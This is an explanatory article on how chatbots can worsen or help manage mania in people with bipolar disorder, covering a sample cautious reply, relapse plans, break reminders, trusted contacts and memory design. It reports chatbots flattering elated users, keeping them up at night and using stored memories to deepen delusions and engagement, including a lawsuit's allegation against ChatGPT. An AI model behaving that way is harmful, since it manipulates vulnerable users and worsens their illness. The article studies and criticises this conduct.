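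The recommended reply uses the first three levels. Nobody has tested it on real users.

| Line in the reply | Why it is there | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Interviewing eleven shopkeepers before building anything was a good move." | It praises one thing the user did, which deserves it | Research on sycophancy |
| "Nine of them have a delivery problem, but you don't know yet whether any would pay you to fix it." | It identifies the main gap without dismissing the idea | Confidence checks in GOALS |
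| "You've slept about nine hours in three nights and feel great. That can mean your mood is running high, which makes plans look safer than they are." | It names the sign and explains why it matters, without a diagnosis | Symptoms of mania, and experiments on confidence |
| "I'd hold the letter until Thursday, after two proper nights' sleep. A resignation is hard to take back." | It asks for a short delay, gives the reason and leaves the decision to the user | The 48-hour rule |
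| "Before then, show the plan to two people you trust." | It involves people who can see how the user is behaving | The two-person rule |
| "Three nights like this are also worth a call to your doctor in the morning, even if you feel well." | It gives a specific time and anticipates the objection that nothing is wrong | The survey of psychiatrists |
| "Let's stop here for tonight. We can go through the costs tomorrow." | It ends the conversation without rejecting the project, and asks no question | Pacing in GOALS |

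Seven lines may be too many for someone whose thoughts are racing. A shorter reply should keep the lines about sleep, the letter and stopping for the night, because correcting a mistake about the market can wait until morning.

The user may well reply that the chatbot sounds like their jealous colleagues. The chatbot can then concede what is uncertain and repeat the one request that matters, for example by saying, "You may be right about the idea. I'd still wait until Thursday to send the letter." It should not defend itself or produce more evidence. It could also offer to draft something reversible, such as a request for a week's leave or a meeting with the manager on Thursday, to give the user another outlet for the urge to act.

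If the user still insists on the letter, the chatbot could reasonably help or refuse. Resigning is legal and the decision is the user's, and a refusal could send them to a chatbot that flatters them. But polishing the letter makes it easier to send at nine. The best compromise is probably a short, courteous letter that keeps the employer's goodwill, and one more sentence on why it should wait. A request to move the family's savings tonight would justify a firmer response, because other people would share the loss and a polite letter could not help recover the money.

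## What can be arranged outside the conversation?

People with bipolar disorder can set limits on their chatbot use while they are well, and relatives, clinicians and developers can help them keep to those limits. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered adults break reminders, and ChatGPT users could name a trusted contact. But users can dismiss the reminders with a tap, and the contact feature covers only self-harm. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these measures prevents mania.

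### Why one good reply isn't enough

A user who dislikes a cautious reply has several ways around it. They can open a new chat and leave out the missing sleep, switch to another company's model, or argue until the chatbot gives in. Suppose each fresh attempt has a 10% chance of producing an enthusiastic reply. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one such reply in six attempts is

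1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

A manic user has the energy for six attempts and may give the most weight to the reply that agreed.

Morrin also points out in JMIR Mental Health that people can deteriorate without the chatbot producing any overtly unsafe text. Helping to format one chapter at 4 a.m. is harmless, but forty such requests can keep someone awake all night.

### A relapse plan that didn't cover chatbots

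The Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, a course for clinicians created with JMIR Mental Health, includes the case of Daniel R., a 27-year-old software developer with bipolar II disorder. *What SODP's Learning Collaborative Revealed* (Ledley and Granof, 2026) describes the course's cases as "hypothetical composites", so Daniel's case is not evidence that chatbots cause relapses. It is still useful for checking whether an ordinary relapse plan would work for a patient who uses a chatbot.

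Daniel has been stable for two years on lamotrigine, a mood stabiliser. His plan lists his warning signs from earliest to latest, starting with reduced sleep and the feeling that he has never thought so clearly. He has twice called his clinician when he began sleeping less. Then he spends his nights for three weeks writing a book with a general-purpose chatbot. He sleeps two or three hours without feeling tired, produces more than 200 pages and starts tapering his medication because he thinks it dulls his mind. He likes that the chatbot keeps up with him, never challenges the project and is available at 3 a.m.

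Both of Daniel's earliest signs appear, but this time he takes them for productivity, and his partner alerts the clinician. The plan relied on Daniel to recognise the signs and make the call, so it failed when he lost insight. A plan that covered chatbots could have set a time to stop each night and asked his partner to call if he ignored it. It could also have included what Daniel said, when he was well, about the projects he starts in high moods: "a week later I look at it, and it's nonsense."

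### Instructions written while well

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, recommend a similar arrangement for psychosis, in which "digital advance statements" build a person's relapse plan into the chatbot's behaviour. According to Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, the patient, ideally with a clinician, lists the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs, gives the chatbot permission to intervene gently if any of these reappear, and writes a message for it to show then. The proposal rests on a review of fewer than 20 reported cases, and Morrin's group has not tested it.

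For someone prone to mania, the instructions would deal more with sleep, money and work. The examples below are invented.

| Instruction written while well | How an elated user could get round it | Firmer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me to stop at midnight." | Ignore the message | The app closes at midnight |
| "Do not help me quit my job at night." | Ask for a letter "for a friend", or use another chatbot | A relative agrees to read any resignation letter first |
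| "If I say I've never thought this clearly, show me my note." | Use different words | The user's partner knows the same warning sign |

All three instructions fail if the user can delete them at 2 a.m. A developer could let users tighten such settings immediately but delay any loosening, such as a later bedtime, by two days. This would apply the 48-hour rule to the limits themselves, though nobody seems to have tried it with manic users.

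Many people with bipolar disorder say they would want to be held to their earlier wishes. A self-binding directive is a statement, written while well, that asks clinicians to overrule the person's refusal of treatment in a future severe episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 565 people with the diagnosis, of whom 82% supported the idea. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who rejected it, 40% thought their views when unwell were still valid. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so.

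The hardest problem with these directives is deciding when a person has become too ill to decide for themselves. A chatbot bedtime largely avoids this problem because it can apply every night, whether or not the user is ill. Locking someone out of an app until morning also needs less justification than treating them against their will, because they lose far less.

People might rarely write instructions for a chatbot in advance. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, found two surveys in which only about 11% and 17% of people with bipolar disorder had made a formal advance statement requesting particular treatment. The wishes people write down while well are also not always cautious. In *Why have I not been told about this?*, a survey of people with bipolar disorder, 20% wanted to use an advance plan to refuse all medication. A chatbot should therefore follow instructions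 about bedtimes and letters, and leave instructions about treatment to clinicians.

### A trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature for adults that started rolling out in May 2026. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see serious danger, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason but no chat text.

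The feature would not have helped Daniel, who was delighted with his book and never mentioned self-harm. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including during an episode. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up, which is a good reason to set it up while well. People in a first episode are unlikely to have chosen a contact, and Futurism reports that harmful spirals have also affected users with no diagnosed history of serious mental illness.

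OpenAI could extend the feature to mania by letting users choose their own triggers, such as sleeping very little for three nights without feeling tired. False alarms would still be common, but they would matter less if the user had agreed in advance that the contact would respond to an alert by calling and asking about sleep. The choice of contact also matters, since a controlling partner could use the alerts to discredit the user. Some people may prefer to give a friend their list of warning signs without involving OpenAI.

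### Reminders and night-time limits

ChatGPT has had break reminders since August 2025. They are pop-ups that the user taps to continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. In July 2026, Anthropic announced optional break reminders and "quiet hours" in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*. The user picks the days and times in advance, which suits someone planning for a future high mood. But Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that "neither is a hard lock".

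| Feature | What it does | How the user can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | Suggests a break during a long chat | Tap to continue |
| Claude break reminder | Appears after a daily amount of time the user has chosen | Snooze or dismiss it |
| Claude quiet hours | Reminds the user that they set this time aside | Choose "Continue" |
| ChatGPT quiet hours for teenagers | Blocks a linked teen account during hours a parent sets | Use another account or chatbot |

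OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a block for teenagers, so a real lock is technically possible. Adults could choose one for themselves. A lock on the whole phone would also cover other chatbots, but it should leave calls and emergency services available.

Limiting chatbot use at night probably makes more sense for mania than limiting total use, because a person can chat for three hours in the afternoon without losing sleep. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists night-time, prolonged and solitary use as likely risk factors that people can change, though this is an inference from what is known about psychosis.

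Anthropic's announcement and help page don't report whether anyone stopped earlier or slept more. OpenAI says it judges success by return visits, not session length, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). That gives the company less reason to prolong a chat, but a user who returns at 3 a.m. every night would still count as a success.

People may also stop noticing reminders. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings as they repeat, and calls for longer trials. Suppose a reminder appears every hour from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., and 20% of the people still chatting stop after each one. After four reminders, 41% are still chatting (0.8⁴). If each reminder instead works half as well as the one before, 67% are still chatting. Those who remain are likely to include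 the most energetic users, who most need the reminders.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several other design options from earlier research, including a screen that gradually fades or shuts down after prolonged use so that people have time to finish. This might work better than a sudden lock for an elated user, who could save their work and would have nobody to argue with.

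Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Claude advised users to rest at the wrong time, some found it thoughtful and others found it annoying. Users can avoid the bad timing by setting the schedule themselves.

### Memory and default style

Stored memories can carry a delusion from one chat into the next. Morrin and colleagues found that memory features, along with sycophancy, strengthened people's convictions in the cases they reviewed. Brinsa reports in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that Michael Lines's lawsuit alleges ChatGPT stored his diagnosis, medication, relationships and beliefs, and used them to create intimacy and keep him talking. No court has ruled on this allegation, but if it is true, ChatGPT also had the information it needed to be more careful.

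Switching memory off would stop a belief from spreading that way, but it would also remove a record of what is normal for the user. Claude's usage dashboard shows a person's busiest day and peak hour, according to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*. If the peak moved from 3 p.m. to 3 a.m. within two weeks, that would be worth showing to a clinician, though the dashboard records chatting, not sleep. Anthropic offers the dashboard only to users who have memory turned on, so they can't keep the usage record without the memories. Anthropic also never puts distress-related topics first in the summary, which protects users' feelings but makes the summary a poor place to look for symptoms.

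A better design would have the chatbot keep the user's normal bedtime, warning signs and instructions in memory, but discard its own past verdicts, such as that a theory is a breakthrough. The user could review the saved information with a clinician every few months.

A chatbot's default style matters because an elated person is unlikely to ask for a calmer one. Users could add a short instruction against flattery, like the one Keough tested, to their settings while they are well. This might not curb the chatbot's excited tone, however.

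### What clinicians and relatives can do

Clinicians can start by asking patients about their chatbot use. Ledley and Granof warn that patients may hide it for fear of stigma, and recommend asking directly and without judgement. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models a patient uses, what for, how often, and how this affects work and relationships. For patients with bipolar disorder, it would also help to ask what time the chats end and whether they are tired the next day.

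Asking about AI use is relevant to many patients. An estimated 48.7% of US adults with mental health conditions had used a language model for psychiatric support in the past year, according to a conference session covered in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage*. Only about a third of respondents in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* had encountered someone using AI for their mental health. Some clinicians may be missing this use, although the two figures measure different things. Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, said in *AI and psychosis* that he now asks his own patients, though he had not yet treated anyone with psychosis triggered by a chatbot.

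Clinicians don't agree on what to do with the answer. Every case in the Society of Digital Psychiatry's course drew conflicting suggestions from experienced practitioners. The society asks clinicians to consider motivational interviewing and harm reduction, which aims to make a risky habit safer without requiring the person to give it up. With Daniel, a clinician could offer to read the book in a month rather than argue about it, and ask him to stop at eleven tonight and talk about restarting his lamotrigine. Some clinicians have considered looking at the chatbot with the patient. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), the psychiatrist Richard Miller describes patients with bipolar disorder who bring in advice from ChatGPT, and explains how clinicians can correct the errors while respecting the patient's curiosity.

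During an acute episode, clinicians may need to restrict access to chatbots, as in the "no ChatGPT" care plan. The case report recommends exploring such restrictions with patients when there is a clinical need. At home, relatives usually have no right to take an adult's phone, but the person is more likely to hand it over at night if they agreed to do so beforehand and have a basic phone for calls.

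Relatives also need to know what to look for. Taylor's list of signs of psychosis includes withdrawing from other people and falling behind at work or school. Someone in early mania may instead become more sociable and productive, so changes in sleep and spending are better signs. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recommends teaching patients how sycophancy works and involving their families, but this advice is for psychosis and isn't based on a trial.

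Advice from professional bodies is more general. The American Medical Informatics Association's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) calls for clear routes from a chatbot to human help, and for chatbots to add to clinical care without replacing it. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, supports choosing a trusted person in advance. His association worked with OpenAI on Trusted Contact. Østergaard, whose advice is the most specific to bipolar disorder, recommends that anyone who knows they are vulnerable to it, including through family history, be very careful with chatbots, and that psychiatric services explain this to patients and relatives.

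### What strict limits could take away

Bipolar disorder also causes depression, so a lock that protects someone during a high mood could leave them alone with suicidal thoughts a few months later. Users quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that chatbots eased their loneliness and helped them through panic attacks, and one admitted talking to a character at night "when I should be asleep". People with bipolar disorder may face the same conflict between company and sleep, though the study was not about them. One compromise would be a restricted night mode that offers brief support and crisis numbers but doesn't help with projects.

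Chatbots could also help with routine care. A chatbot could ask each evening how long the user slept and how tired they feel, then chart the answers for the next appointment. It could explain why lithium requires blood tests, or help someone write a relapse plan. AMIA's paper gives the example of monitoring patients after they leave hospital following psychosis. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* found ten studies of AI systems for spotting relapse. Most of the systems used phones or wearable devices, and their accuracy varied. These studies involved psychotic disorders, so the accuracy may differ for mania.

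Limits that companies impose without warning can themselves cause distress. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites evidence that sudden restrictions can make users feel that a companion has died, and favours gentle, non-judgemental prompts. Adults may object for other reasons. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reports that some GPT-4o users were upset when OpenAI began automatically moving sensitive conversations to a different system. Letting users choose their own limits respects their autonomy more, but users who give the company a list of their personal warning signs still reveal that they have a mental illness. Keeping the list on the user's own device would reduce that risk.

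### Safety tests and legal duties

Østergaard wants governments to require chatbots to pass "psychological safety tests" before release. The simulated manic users from Weilnhammer and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point. A test for mania should run over several simulated nights, with memory switched on, in the same app that people use. Developers would also need to repeat the test for each update, because an update can change a model already in use, as the April 2025 update did when it made GPT-4o more flattering.

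Early American laws on companion chatbots focus on suicide and children. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide and self-harm protocol, but it requires break reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. As enacted, neither law mentions mania. An elated adult who talks all night about a business plan would get at most New York's reminder that the chatbot isn't a person. Daniel, who called his chatbot a "thought partner", had never believed it was one.
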